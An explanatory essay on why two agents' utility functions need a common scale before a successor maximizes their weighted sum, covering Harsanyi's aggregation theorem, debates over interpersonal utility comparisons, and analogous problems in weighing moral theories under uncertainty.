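# Putting rival agents' utilities on a common scale before merging their objectives

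## Why does a weighted sum of two agents' goals need a common scale?

Two agents with different goals can fight, trade, or divide what there is between them. They can also merge by building a single successor, handing everything over to it, and letting it pursue a mixture of their goals. The usual method for mixing them comes from economics. It describes each agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The successor multiplies each agent's numbers by a weight, adds the results, and aims for the highest total.

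An agent's preferences determine its utility function only up to a choice of unit, much as a table's length has no number until someone picks metres or feet. Nothing makes two agents use the same unit, so the same goals and the same weights in the sum can lead the successor to opposite choices, depending on which units were chosen. A normalization is a rule that picks one version of each agent's function so that the numbers can be added.

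The idea of merging AIs in this way goes back at least to Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on advanced AI. Dai began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on agency costs, the losses that come from managers and staff with purposes of their own. Two AIs could merge without agency costs, because their successor would have no purposes beyond the ones they gave it. Each AI would have to check once, during construction, that the new AI would optimize the function they had agreed on. Dai's impression, for which he gave no argument, was that this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. If the analysis was right, he wrote, any society of AIs might voluntarily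 merge into one. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could get the same effect by adopting a common function, with a trusted third party to enforce the deal. That process might stall when only two groups were left, since there would be no third party.

Dai proposed a weighted average of the two agents' utility functions and, in a closing note, of their beliefs, which matters when they disagree about the facts. He did not discuss how to set the weights. Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, suggested a way to do so, which he called a "values handshake" (LessWrong reproduces the passage in its entry on the term). In his example, humans make an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in Andromeda make one that wants thumbtacks. War would waste resources on arms and leave the winner exposed to third parties, and the loser might wreck everything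 out of spite. Two superintelligences could probably predict the result without fighting, so they merge in proportion to their strength. If the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning, the successor pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Compared with a treaty that gives each side half the universe, the merger lets every resource go to whichever product it suits best, and a third party would face a united front.

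Dai later returned to the theme in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, where merging is an example of how AIs might coordinate more easily than humans can. Merging in this way assumes that each AI has a utility function, or something close to one, that the builders can copy into the successor. An AI whose goals are spread through a neural network may not meet this condition. Suppose that it does, and that both sides accept weights of 60 and 40. (Whether a chance of victory is the right source for those weights is a question about bargaining.) The weights still have to be multiplied by the two AIs' utility functions.

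### Where the numbers come from

Asking an agent to rank outcomes reveals only their order. To learn how far apart the outcomes are, you have to offer the agent gambles. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the method with fruit. Suppose you like bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least, and we assign bananas a utility of 1 and coconuts 0. Your utility for a strawberry is the probability s at which you would be just as happy with a strawberry for certain as with a gamble that yields a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. Strawberries lie midway between the other two if s is one half, and close to coconuts if you would give up a strawberry for a slim chance of a banana.

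The method works for any agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it ranks a first gamble at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, it ranks the first at least as high as the third.
- Independence: if it prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of some third gamble into both leaves that preference alone.
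- Continuity: when one gamble is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is preferable to the middle one, and some other mixture is less preferable.

Given these assumptions, the utility of a gamble equals the expected utility of its outcomes, and showing this takes little more than the arithmetic of probability. For example, a coin flip might give you either an apple (utility a) or a strawberry (utility s). If you replace each fruit with the banana-or-coconut gamble that you rate equal to it, the coin flip becomes a longer gamble that ends in a banana with probability 0.5a + 0.5s, so that is its utility.

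Bananas and coconuts had no special claim to be the endpoints, however. Someone who built the scale on two other fruits would get different numbers, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the conversion:

new utility = (new utility of banana − new utility of coconut) × old utility + new utility of coconut

The new scale is the old one multiplied by a positive constant, with another constant added. Both scales predict the same choice between every pair of gambles, so no observation of the agent's choices could favour one over the other. Only the ratios between gaps are the same on every such scale, so if the step from coconut to strawberry is a fifth of the step from coconut to banana on one, it is a fifth on all of them. Harsanyi (1955) observed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that even two people with identical preferences over gambles may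 differ in their absolute levels of utility, because the preferences fix neither the zero point nor the unit.

### Two agents, four outcomes

Suppose two agents, A and B, are considering a merger in a world with four possible outcomes: P, P′, Q and R. P′ differs from P only in something neither agent cares about, such as the colour of a distant rock. A assigns a utility of 10 to P and P′ and 0 to Q and R. B likes Q best and R least, and is indifferent between getting P for certain and a 20 percent chance of Q with R otherwise. If B's scale runs from 0 for R to 10 for Q, P is worth 2 to B. The merged agent gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4.

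| Outcome | A | B | 0.6 × A + 0.4 × B | B, written ten times larger | 0.6 × A + 0.4 × larger B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 20 | 14 |
| P′ | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 4 | 100 | 40 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of numbers, the successor is indifferent between P and P′ and brings about one of them. With the second, it brings about Q, even though B's preferences have not changed. On the larger scale P is worth 20 and Q is worth 100, so B still rates P exactly as highly as a 20 percent chance of Q, and it ranks every other gamble as before. The larger numbers describe B's preferences just as accurately as the smaller ones, so A could not accuse B of exaggerating. A factor of ten is also more than is needed, since Q overtakes P once B's numbers are multiplied by more than 1.875.

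Adding a constant to B's utilities doesn't change how the successor ranks its options, because every total rises by the same amount. If B adds 50 to each of its original numbers, every total in the fourth column rises by 0.4 × 50 = 20, to 26.8, 26.8, 24 and 20. The totals for gambles also rise by 20, because their probabilities add up to one. Multiplying B's numbers can change the ranking, because it stretches the gaps between B's outcomes while A's gaps stay the same.

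Splitting P into P and P′ has no effect on any of this, but it raises the number of outcomes from three to four, and two of the four now suit A. Some rules for fixing the unit depend on the number of outcomes, so under those rules the distant rock can affect the unit.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the main reason to combine the agents' goals with a weighted sum rather than some other formula. The theorem is about evaluating what is good for a group of people, but the reasoning carries over to two agents and their successor.

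An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better for one agent and at least as good for the others. In the example R fails the test, since both agents prefer P, while P, P′ and Q pass. Agents designing a successor would hardly accept one that chose R with P available. The theorem applies the same thought to gambles. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses the economist John Weymark's careful version of the theorem, which has three premises. Each individual's preferences over gambles have a utility function. So do the group's. And the group respects unanimity, which comes in grades of strength:

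- If the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' functions plus a constant, though some weights may be negative.
- If the group also ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative.
- If, further, the group strictly prefers a gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight is positive.

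Harsanyi's own paper assumed only the first, and he remarked in a note that ruling out negative weights would take one more postulate.

We can check this by hand for the four outcomes. Let the successor's utility be 0 for R, 1 for Q, and p for P. Both agents are indifferent between P and P′, so P′ must also get p. B is indifferent between P and a gamble that gives Q with a probability of 20 percent and R otherwise, while A prefers P. A successor that respects unanimity must therefore prefer P too. The gamble is worth 0.2 on the successor's scale, so p must be greater than 0.2. Any such p corresponds to a weighted sum, with weight (p − 0.2)/10 on A's numbers and 1/10 on B's original ones. This sum gives (p − 0.2) + 0.2 = p for P and 1 for Q.

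So the premises require a weighted sum, but they allow every value of p above 0.2. The successor in the fourth column of the table has p = 6.8/4 = 1.7, and the one in the last column has p = 14/40 = 0.35. Both are coherent and respect unanimity, but one chooses P and the other chooses Q, and A and B care a good deal which successor they build.

The general proof, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present it, compares two lotteries. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, and both rank coconuts last. In the first lottery, a coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the second, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Each person has the same 50 percent chance in both lotteries, so both are indifferent between them, and the group must be as well. The group's value for pleasing both at once is therefore its value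 for pleasing Ann alone plus its value for pleasing Bob alone, on a scale where two coconuts count as zero. The weight on Ann's utility is the group's utility when she gets her favourite outcome and Bob gets his least favourite. This weight is an input to the theorem, because it depends on how the group ranks Ann's good fortune against Bob's, and no premise determines that ranking.

The proof assumes that one can combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi left this unstated until 1992, and A and B do not satisfy it, since none of their outcomes gives both of them their best. The theorem holds without the assumption, but the proof then needs linear algebra and the weights may not be unique. For instance, if B had exactly A's preferences and the same utility function represented both, weights of 60–40 and 10–90 would produce the same successor. Pivato's statement excludes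 such cases by requiring, for each individual, two gambles between which only that individual has a preference. A and B meet this condition, as the comparisons of P with the 20 percent gamble and of Q with R show. Once someone has chosen the utility functions, the weights are therefore unique up to a common factor.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that the group's preferences obey independence. Suppose two lotteries each give one unit of utility to one person and nothing to the other, with a different person favoured in each, and the group is indifferent between them. Independence then implies that a coin flip between the lotteries is no better than either one, although the flip looks fairer because it gives both people a chance. Someone persuaded by this will want a group preference that is not a weighted sum. The objection is weaker for AIs that set out to build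 an expected utility maximizer, as Dai's do, because the successor obeys independence by design.

### The weight and the unit cannot be told apart

Suppose B doubles its numbers and the agents halve B's weight to compensate. P is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8 and Q is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4, just as at the start. The successor's choices depend only on the product of weight and unit. The successor that prefers P has weights of 60–40 if B's scale runs to 10. If B's scale runs to 100, the same successor has weights of 0.6 and 0.04, or roughly 94–6. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, because the unit is arbitrary, the weights can be built into the utility functions, which turns any weighted sum into an unweighted one. Multiplying A's numbers by 0.6 and B's by 0.4, for example, turns the 60–40 successor into one that counts both agents equally.

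Two agents who agree on "60–40", or even "equal weights", therefore haven't settled which successor to build until they also agree on units. Whether they fix the unit first and argue about the weights, or fix the weights first and argue about the unit, they are arguing over the same number (p, in the example).

A group's preferences can reveal a common scale for its members' utilities, unless those preferences are exactly a weighted sum of the utilities. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, shows that this "knife-edge case" is the only one in which the weights cannot be separated from the units. Suppose a group instead scores each option partly by its members' average utility and partly by the utility of whoever is worst off. It then reacts differently to a transfer between two members depending on which is worse off, and its reaction changes at the point where it regards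 them as equally well off. An observer who finds that point has found a common scale. As the share given to the worst-off member shrinks to zero, the change in reaction vanishes and the observer can no longer recover the scale.

This does little to help agents planning a merger. An observer can infer the comparison from a group preference that already exists, but A and B have yet to choose theirs. To adopt a rule that attends to the worse-off party, they would first have to decide which party that is. They would also have to give up expected utility maximization for the successor, except when A's and B's interests do not conflict.

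### The weights as a slope

A graph makes the dependence on units easy to see. Each outcome is a point, with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. P and P′ are both at (10, 2), Q is at (0, 10), and R is at the origin. A gamble between two outcomes lies on the straight line between their points, so the achievable utility pairs form a triangle with corners P, Q and R. The Pareto-optimal pairs form the edge from P to Q, because at any other point in the triangle, one agent can be made better off without making the other worse off.

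All the points with the same weighted total also lie on a straight line, whose slope is minus A's weight divided by B's. The successor in effect moves this line outwards, away from R, and picks the last point of the triangle that the line touches. At 60–40 the line's slope is −1.5. The edge from P to Q has a slope of −0.8, because B gains 8 while A loses 10. The line is steeper than the edge, so it touches P last. Multiplying B's numbers by ten stretches the drawing vertically and changes the edge's slope to −8. The line's slope stays at −1.5 because it depends only on the weights, so the line now touches Q last.

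The ratio of the weights sets the rate at which the successor trades one agent's utility for the other's. With weights of 60–40 in A's favor, it will give up one unit of A's utility for more than 1.5 units of B's. Like an exchange rate between two unnamed currencies, that rate is meaningless unless the units are specified.

The drawing also shows that a weighted sum is a poor way to find a compromise between the agents. Unless the line has the same slope as the edge, it touches the triangle at a corner and one agent gets its favourite. The slopes match only at weights of 4 to 5 on the original numbers, and even then a coin flip between P and Q only ties with P and Q themselves. Alexander's "60-40 mix" has the same problem. Suppose that each tonne of metal makes equally many paperclips or thumbtacks, and that each AI's utility is the number of its favourite objects. A successor with weights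 of 0.6 and 0.4 would make only paperclips. If the thumbtack AI's utility were instead ten points per thumbtack, the successor would make only thumbtacks.

The successor makes a mixture of both objects only if there are diminishing returns, so that the edge of the achievable set is a curve. If each AI's utility is the logarithm of its number of objects, the 60–40 successor puts 60 percent of the metal into paperclips and 40 percent into thumbtacks. But the split still depends on the units chosen for each utility. Multiplying the thumbtack AI's logarithm by ten, which again changes none of its preferences, reduces the share for paperclips to 13 percent.

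## Is there a fact about whose preferences are stronger?

The successor brings about P if B's utilities run from 0 to 10, and Q if they run from 0 to 100. One way to choose between the scales would be to find out how much B cares about its outcomes compared with how much A cares about its own, and then pick units to match. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether there is a fact to find out in such comparisons, mostly when comparing people. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, wanted governments to maximize the total of everyone's happiness. Yet he wrote of adding up different people's happiness that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*).

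### Robbins's denial

In the 1930s the argument was about redistribution. Many English economists reasoned that the more of something people have, the less they value one more unit of it. They concluded that an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility as long as production doesn't suffer. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected that the first step describes how one person values successive pounds and gives no way to compare the rich man's valuation with the poor man's.

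He argued that two observers who disagree about whether someone prefers n to m can ask the person, or offer the choice and watch. But suppose they disagree about whether a man with £1,000 a year gets more satisfaction from it than another man gets from £2,000. Asking the men would not settle it, because each may insist that he gets more, and neither can look into the other's mind. A blood test would measure their blood, not their satisfaction. Economists can explain trade without comparing people's satisfaction, because a sale of bread requires only that the customer prefers the loaf to the sixpence and the baker prefers the sixpence to the loaf.

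When setting taxes, Western democracies assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Robbins regarded this as a convention. If a visitor claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we could call the claim hateful, but we could not show that it was false. Robbins thought governments could still defend the assumption of equality on grounds of convenience or ethics, though not of science. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod as very slender.

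*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) distinguishes two possibilities that the visitor's claim leaves open. A comparison is underdetermined if more than one answer fits all the evidence. It is indeterminate if there is also no fact about which answer is right. Robbins's examples show at most that comparisons are underdetermined. Whether the comparisons are also indeterminate depends on what "utility" refers to.

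### Utility as happiness and utility as choice

The economist Arthur Pigou complained in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that his colleagues used "utility" both for the satisfaction people get from something and for how much they desire it. The two needn't be proportional, since people sometimes strongly desire things that disappoint them. Pigou used the word only for satisfaction. In the theory of gambles, which supplied the numbers for A and B, "utility" means a record of choices.

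If utility is felt happiness, there may well be a fact about whether Ann's headache hurts more than Bob's, even if nobody can discover it. Feelings might also have a natural unit, such as the smallest change a person can notice, though that change may not matter equally in everyone. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, looks for a common measure in the brain. If each type of feeling corresponds to a type of brain state, finding the same state in two people is evidence that they feel the same. Sevilla leaves open whether the intensity of any single feeling is proportional to how well a person's whole life is going. Ng (1997) argues that economists should work with choices where these are enough, but should be willing to compare feelings where they aren't.

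If utility is a record of choices, the numbers represent only the agent's preferences. B's choices among gambles show, for example, how large its step from R to P is relative to its step from P to Q. Comparing one of A's steps with one of B's in the same way would require ranking a gain for A against a gain for B, and neither agent's preferences over the four outcomes include such a ranking. So there is no further fact about strength of preference for the units to match. The visitor's boast about his caste's satisfactions was a claim about feelings, so it could at least have been false.

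The two readings also have different implications for the "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a being that gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. If utility is happiness, such a being is possible, and its feelings would be far more intense than ours. If utility is a record of choices, we can create a monster just by changing the units, as the larger scale did for B, so the idea makes sense only once the agents have adopted a normalization. An agent may then have disproportionate influence under that rule.

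### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi thought that Robbins and others influenced by logical positivism had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of such comparisons. His dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) starts with the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. You would probably give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, which requires comparing your friends' enjoyment. You do so by imagining yourself in each friend's place, with that friend's tastes.

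Harsanyi wrote this as a formula in which a person's utility is V(x, R). Here x stands for the person's resources and circumstances, and R lists the psychological characteristics that come from their genes, education and experience. V represents the psychological laws that turn x and R into utility, and it is the same for everyone because R accounts for all the differences between people. We know V only roughly, so we make mistakes, particularly about people from very different backgrounds. But Harsanyi argued that a judgement can be meaningful even if it is easy to get wrong.

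In Harsanyi's earlier version of the idea, from 1953, a person ranks outcomes such as "being Adam and washing the dishes" alongside "being Eve and washing the dishes". Narens and Skyrms (2017), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, point out that this gives Adam and Eve each an exchange rate between his utilities and hers, but the two rates may differ. Harsanyi assumed that everyone would agree at some deeper level. Narens and Skyrms find this assumption debatable and do without it.

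The formula also fails to determine the unit of utility. Suppose we multiply V by 10 for everyone with characteristics like Eve's and leave it unchanged for everyone else. The new function predicts exactly the same choices as the old one, so we could not learn which to use by studying how genes and upbringing shape people's preferences. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1871 that if one mind were a thousand times more sensitive than another in every respect, we would never notice.

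Harsanyi's best defence is that Adam and Eve have similar bodies and brains, so it would be strange to assume, without evidence, a hidden tenfold difference in the strength of their preferences. We make the same sort of inference when we assume that other people feel pain at all. This is a good reason to treat similar people's feelings as comparable, but it doesn't help if utility is only a record of choices, because then there is no hidden quantity to infer.

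### Hausman's argument for the zero-one rule

The philosopher Daniel Hausman worked out what the choice reading implies in a 1995 article, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. He examined the theory that people are well off to the extent that their preferences are satisfied, meaning that the world is as they prefer it, whatever they feel. He argued that if that theory is correct, the only way to compare two people is the zero-one rule, which sets the bottom of each person's preference ranking to 0 and the top to 1.

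Sevilla restates the central step by supposing that he and John have each got their best possible outcome. Neither could have his preferences satisfied any further. To say that John was better off, we would have to rely on something besides preferences, such as how cheerful he was, and the theory rules that out. So the two must be equally well off, and by the same reasoning they are equally badly off when each has his worst outcome. Gambles fix the points in between, as they did for strawberries between coconuts and bananas. This argument doesn't rely on fairness, the usual defence of the rule, but it does require everyone's utilities to have an upper and a lower limit, since a ranking that goes on forever has no top to set to 1.

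Hausman argued that preference satisfaction can only be compared in this way, but he rejected the results as comparisons of how well off people are. If John is depressed even with his best outcome and Sevilla is happy with his, the rule still counts them as equally well off. The ranking also covers everything a person has conceived of, so if someone can imagine extraordinary bliss, the top of their scale is higher and an ordinary life sits lower on it. Because morality needs acceptable comparisons of well-being, Hausman concluded that well-being must be something other than the satisfaction of preferences.

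Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, argues that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She adds that if a conception of well-being had to yield ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible conceptions would also face difficulties. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, also deny that the rule is the only option. One could, for example, equalize the variance of people's utilities rather than their range. Hausman could reply that a variance depends on how probable we take each option to be, which preferences alone don't determine.

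For agents planning a merger, the more serious gap is between comparing the endpoints and deciding what to trade for what. Someone can accept that John and Sevilla both have all they could want and still reject moving John a tenth of the way down his ranking to move Sevilla slightly more than a tenth of the way up his.

### Comparisons as conventions

If there is no fact to discover, it is puzzling that people make these comparisons every day and often agree on them. Narens and Skyrms explain the agreement as a convention. Adam washes the dishes because he judges that Eve would mind doing it more. In their model Adam and Eve know each other's preferences perfectly, but each has a separate opinion about the exchange rate between their utilities. Adam's opinion is

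a = (Eve's best − Eve's worst) / (Adam's best − Adam's worst)

where all four numbers come from a single scale on which Adam ranks Eve's outcomes along with his own. If he multiplied that scale by ten, the top and bottom of the fraction would both grow tenfold and a would stay the same. Eve has her own figure, e, for the same rate. When a and e are far apart, the couple run into trouble: both may leave the dishes for the other, or both may insist on doing them.

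Narens and Skyrms allow the two to adjust quickly or slowly after each disagreement, and one to move more than the other. They assume only that each adjustment changes the gap between a and e from d to f(d), where f is a continuous function, f(0) is 0, and f(d) is smaller than d whenever d is positive. The gap then shrinks towards zero. It falls every time and can't become negative, so it must approach some limit. Because f is continuous, f must leave that limit unchanged, and zero is the only number for which that is true.

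The agreed rate depends on where the two start and how fast each moves towards the other. A begins by thinking that B's whole range, from R to Q, counts for as much as A's own range, while B thinks it counts for three times as much. Suppose they adjust at the speeds Narens and Skyrms use for Adam and Eve in their illustration, so that in each round A moves an eighth of the gap towards B, and B moves two eighths towards A. After one round they stand at 1.25 and 2.5, and they eventually settle on 1⅔. With weights of 60 and 40, the successor chooses Q only if the rate is above 1.875, so it chooses P. If A moves twice as fast as B instead, they settle on 2⅓ and the successor chooses Q. Both rates are stable once reached, and neither is more accurate than the other.

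The theorem undercuts the argument that people's agreement about comparisons is evidence of an underlying fact, since they could reach agreement without one. It doesn't show that real couples did so. Narens and the psychologist Duncan Luce had earlier proposed a test with three people. Suppose Adam and Eve agree to double her utilities to convert them into his, and Adam and Susanne agree to double his to convert them into hers. If these rates reflect facts, Eve and Susanne, working out their own rate separately, should agree to multiply Eve's utilities by four to convert them into Susanne's. If the rates are conventions, they might agree on three instead. Narens and Skyrms note that such data are hard to find, so the hypothesis remains untested.

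The model also assumes that the gap shrinks. Narens and Skyrms say that one party might refuse to budge in order to exploit the other's good will, and they expect this to end in either a lopsided agreement or a "divorce". Good will is a reasonable assumption for a couple sharing a kitchen, but much less so for two agents who would otherwise fight.

### Agents with nothing in common

If A and B share no biology, upbringing or feelings, A can no longer imagine being B. Even with other humans, Harsanyi doubted that he could judge how much pleasure they got from a very esoteric kind of abstract art. His function V rests on psychological laws that hold for everyone, and there may be no such laws that cover both A and B.

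If B is a program, A can't necessarily learn how strong B's preferences are by reading its code. Suppose A finds a table of utilities whose largest entry is 100. Unless something else in the program depends on the size of the entries, the 100 reflects only the programmer's arbitrary choice of scale.

Comparing brain states fails as well, since the two agents have no type of brain state in common. If B has no feelings, there is no intensity to measure, and a rule that counted only felt happiness would give B no say in the successor. B would then have no reason to accept that rule.

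List proposes two ways to choose between rival comparisons when the evidence fits them all. We can give certain states a special moral status, for instance by declaring that they count equally for everybody, or we can fix a link between utility and something observable. He compares such a link to the linguistic conventions that let us translate even though, according to the philosopher W. V. Quine, rival dictionaries can fit everything that speakers say. A and B have no such conventions to start from. They could stipulate that the electricity an agent uses to pursue an outcome measures how much it wants that outcome, but B could then increase its influence by wasting electricity.

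The zero-one rule can still be used, because it relies only on the agents' preferences. The agents would still have to agree on which outcomes to include, and each would need a best and a worst outcome. An AI that values every additional paperclip equally has no best outcome unless the number of possible paperclips is limited. Hausman's objection that the rule misjudges well-being doesn't apply here, since A and B aren't trying to find out which of them is better off.

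A and B could also agree on a scale by convention, but the numbers they propose will be opening bids in a negotiation. If anything brings the bids together, it will be the prospect of losing the merger. The strangers can therefore base a common scale on the structure of their preferences, such as its range or spread, or on the terms that each would accept in a bargain. In both cases they are choosing a scale, and no observation could show that they chose the wrong one.

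### What a normalization is for

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord are mainly interested in comparing moral theories, but they use people to illustrate three claims that someone might make for a normalization:

- It reports how strengths truly compare. Someone who applies the zero-one rule in this spirit believes that everyone's best outcomes really are equally good for them, and likewise for their worst.
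- It corrects the true comparison for the sake of fairness. A utility monster may really have enormously strong preferences, and we may scale them down to stop it from dictating to everyone else.
- It is a device for reaching agreement where there is no true comparison. Range voting, in which all voters score the options between the same two limits, can be understood in this way.

They do not choose between these aims, because their purpose is to find the best rule of this kind whichever aim one has.

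Rivals need only a way to reach agreement in order to merge. Suppose an instrument could measure the strength of preferences, and it showed that B wants Q ten times as strongly as A wants P. Someone deciding who should get a spare concert ticket would want that kind of information, but A would have no reason to care. A is joining the merger to get more of what it wants than it would by fighting, and the strength of B's desire does nothing to bring P about. If A did care about B's feelings, that would already affect A's own preferences. A might give Q a utility of 3 instead of 0, for instance, and the successor would take account of that without anyone comparing how strongly the two agents want things.

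Scaling down a monster for fairness presupposes a true comparison, which agents that share nothing are unlikely to have. Fairness can still guide their choice of device. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge rules by a principle of equal say, under which theories that a person finds equally probable should have equal influence on that person's decisions. They disagree among themselves about whether the principle bears on how theories truly compare, but they think it clearly bears on the other two aims. Two agents with equal weights could also adopt it.

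However, both would have to agree to it, and each can work out in advance which successor a proposed rule would produce. A will favour rules that lead to P, and B will favour rules that lead to Q.

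## How do people weigh moral theories that have no common unit?

Unlike A and B, someone who is unsure which of two moral theories is right has no stake in the choice of scale, but she also has to make one decision from two sets of numbers in unrelated units. Philosophers have debated her problem since at least 1989, and several of the rules that merging agents could use come from that debate.

### Expected choice-worthiness

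Philosophers call the net strength of the reasons for an option, according to a moral theory, its choice-worthiness. There is some reason not to lie and a much stronger reason not to murder, so the gap in choice-worthiness between a permissible act and a murder is larger than the gap between a permissible act and a lie. A person's credence in a theory is how strongly she believes it, from 0 to 1. The most popular rule for acting under moral uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness:

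expected choice-worthiness of an option = the sum, over all theories, of (credence in the theory × choice-worthiness of the option on that theory)

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give an example that shows the appeal of weighing a moral theory's stakes as well as its probability. You are 60 percent confident that eating meat is fine and 40 percent confident that it is as bad as cannibalism, and you like meat only slightly better than the vegetarian dish. Although meat is probably permissible, it may still be wise to order the vegetables, because you would give up only a little enjoyment to avoid a 40 percent chance of doing something terrible.

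The formula has the same form as a merger, with credences in place of weights. If someone has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that rates P, P′, Q and R as A does, and 0.4 in a theory that rates them as B does, the totals are the same as for the 60–40 successor, and under the formula she should bring about P. If she multiplies the second theory's numbers by ten, she should bring about Q instead, although she has not changed her mind about anything.

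### Average and total utilitarianism

Average utilitarians judge a world by the average well-being of the people in it, and total utilitarians judge it by the sum. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider halving average well-being to quadruple the population. Average utilitarians think this is wrong, and total utilitarians think it is wrong not to do it. Someone who is unsure which theory is right needs to know which mistake would be worse.

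Suppose one world has 8 billion people with a well-being of 1 each, and another has 32 billion people at 0.5. Moving from the first to the second raises total well-being from 8 billion to 16 billion and lowers the average from 1 to 0.5. In a world with only one person, the total and the average are equal, so it seems reasonable to treat total and average utilitarianism as agreeing about such worlds. The change is then a gain of 8 billion if total utilitarianism is right and a loss of 0.5 if average utilitarianism is right. The formula recommends the larger population unless your credence in total utilitarianism is below about one in 16 billion.

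You could instead treat the theories as agreeing about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, which means multiplying the average utilitarian's numbers by 10¹⁰⁰. The loss becomes 0.5 × 10¹⁰⁰, while the gain is still 8 billion. The formula then recommends the smaller population unless your credence in average utilitarianism is below about 10⁻⁹⁰.

Finding a case on which total and average utilitarianism agree does not settle the exchange rate between them. Among worlds with the same number of people, total welfare is average welfare multiplied by that number, so both theories rank the worlds identically and agree on the ratios between the gaps in value. This holds for every population size, but each size gives a different exchange rate.

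Matching the theories at small populations also favours whichever theory's numbers grow fastest with population. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds a third theory, "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average well-being by two to the power of the population. For ten thousand people, the multiplier has more than 3,000 digits. Nobody believes the theory, but unless its unit were adjusted, a credence of one in a trillion would let it outweigh the other two.

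### Fanaticism

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also describe a near-absolutist view of lying, on which it is wrong to tell a lie unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Suppose you have a credence of 99.9999 percent in utilitarianism and 0.0001 percent in this view. The natural way to match the units is to assume that saving a life is worth the same on both, say 1, so that a lie has a cost of 10¹⁰⁰ on the near-absolutist view and no cost in itself on the utilitarian one. Telling a lie that saves n lives then has an expected choice-worthiness of

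0.999999 × n + 0.000001 × (n − 10¹⁰⁰) = n − 10⁹⁴

You should therefore refuse to lie even to save billions of people, although you are almost certain that lying would be right.

This is fanaticism, in which a theory that a person gives almost no credence settles nearly all her decisions because the stakes are enormous under that theory. Here the choice of unit causes it. If you divide all the near-absolutist's numbers by 10¹⁰⁰, the view still ranks every option and gamble as before, but lying to save a single life now scores higher under the formula than not lying.

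Changing the unit doesn't remove every case of fanaticism, though. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but has read that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. That is more than a billion for every human, so even a one-in-a-million credence that they can suffer leaves over a thousand suffering insects per human in expectation. Heiyau therefore gives almost all her time and money to helping insects. She doubts whether insects feel anything, but she can count suffering in the same unit whether they do or not, so her fanaticism comes only from the number of insects.

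Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that fanaticism is a mistake. They cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any decision theory that avoids fanaticism must be "timid", meaning that it sometimes rules out accepting a tiny drop in the chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes in return.

### The two-envelopes problem

In the cases so far, people have chosen the unit by deciding what the theories agree about. People can also choose it without noticing, in the course of a calculation. In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik imagines that two elephants and a human are about to suffer temporary pain, and you can press a button to spare either the elephants or the human. You think it equally likely that all individuals count the same and that they count in proportion to brain size. Tomasik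 supposes, from an outdated estimate, that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human.

| | Helping the elephants, if helping the human is worth 1 | Helping the human, if helping the elephants is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual counts the same | 2 | 0.5 |
| Brain size counts | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average of the two views | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Whether you plan to help the human or the elephants, helping the other looks 25 percent better. This is called the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other. Whichever you pick, the other seems to hold either half or twice as much, so you seem to have a reason to swap, and then to swap back.

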